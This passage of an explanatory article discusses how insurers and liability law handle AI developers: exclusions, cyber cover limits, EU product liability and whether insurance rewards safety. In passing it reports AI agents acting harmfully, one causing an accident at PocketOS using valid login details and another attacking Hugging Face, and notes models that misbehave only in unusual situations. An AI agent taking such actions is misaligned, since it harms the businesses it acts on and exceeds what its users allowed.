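One of the warnings is directly about the cost of a disaster. Anthropic said that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might be able to cover a catastrophic incident. This is more specific than a general warning about reputation, but it gives no figure. Anthropic also mentioned insurers' lack of expertise as well as their limited capacity, so the warning reflects their inexperience as much as the danger.

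### How far the law makes developers pay

Insurers find AI hard to price partly because they don't know what courts will award. Section 230, a 1996 American law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to a Moody's report cited by Hindustan Times, the law may protect AI companies less because their models help create the content. The Character.AI settlement also left open whether a chatbot app can count as a defective product.

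Victims of a rogue agent may also struggle to show what the developer did wrong. The law firm Stewarts writes in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that a developer's professional liability policy generally pays only if someone claims the developer committed a wrongful act. A claimant would have to identify something the developer did or failed to do, and most of the evidence is in the developer's own records.

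The European Union is moving towards stricter liability. Its revised product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product must prove the defect and the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Some people in the American AI industry want the government to take on part of the liability instead. This would weaken developers' reasons to prevent the largest failures, unless the government charged them according to their risk.

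### Exclusions and new cover

General liability insurers don't have to use the standard exclusions for generative AI. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) says that many AI losses still fall under traditional policies. The insurer AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had "no plans to implement" the change, according to aicentral. Another insurer, WR Berkley, proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could apply to almost anything a modern business does. Verisk, which publishes the standard wording, is considering further exclusions for agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes exclusions and says it will advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposes them.

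Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. It also may not cover an accident like the one at PocketOS, where the agent used valid login details and there was no intruder.

According to Stewarts, if an agent attacks a company, as happened to Hugging Face, the victim's ordinary cyber insurance may well pay. The developer's cyber insurance won't automatically cover its liability. After paying, the victim's insurer could try to recover the money from the developer, so in some cases the developer would still face a claim, but from the insurer instead of the victim.

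ITPro's *What is AI insurance?* reports that new AI insurance policies can cover losses from false answers, discrimination, copyright claims and harmful actions by agents. But the amount of cover available is tiny for the largest developers. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the specialist insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that these companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

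The main difficulty for insurers is that one fault in a popular model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Insurance normally works because most customers don't have an accident in the same year. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims caused by the same model.

### Do safer developers pay less for insurance?

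Insurance could reward safety before anything goes wrong. In the invented example, suppose courts made the company pay $5 billion for other people's losses, and an insurer covered that amount for a premium equal to the expected loss. The premium would be $500 million a year without the safety measure and $250 million with it, so the measure would pay for itself. This works only if the insurer can check that the company has reduced the risk. If the insurer charged $375 million either way, the company's only gain from the measure would be the $50 million it saves by avoiding its own losses. Without insurance, the company would have to pay the $5 billion itself, so insurance that ignores safety can leave it with less reason to reduce the risk.

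Hindustan Times reports that some insurers often run simulations to see how likely a model is to make errors before they sell an AI policy. According to ITPro, insurers also need to assess how their customers manage AI. These checks may affect whether a business gets cover and how much it pays. But most of those customers use AI rather than build it, and a test for errors may not detect a model that misbehaves only in unusual situations.

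No public evidence shows that developers with better safety practices get cheaper insurance. Even if they did, the saving would be small at today's limits. Munich Re's AI policy covers at most $50 million, so no developer would pay more than that for it. A developer that got the policy free as a reward for its safety work would therefore save at most a quarter of the cost of the measure in the example.

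Insurance for directors could have more influence because it protects executives personally. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, suggested that it could strengthen the industry's voluntary safety pledge. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the pledge, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to refuse to cover the directors. This would give executives a strong reason to fix known problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from putting problems in writing.
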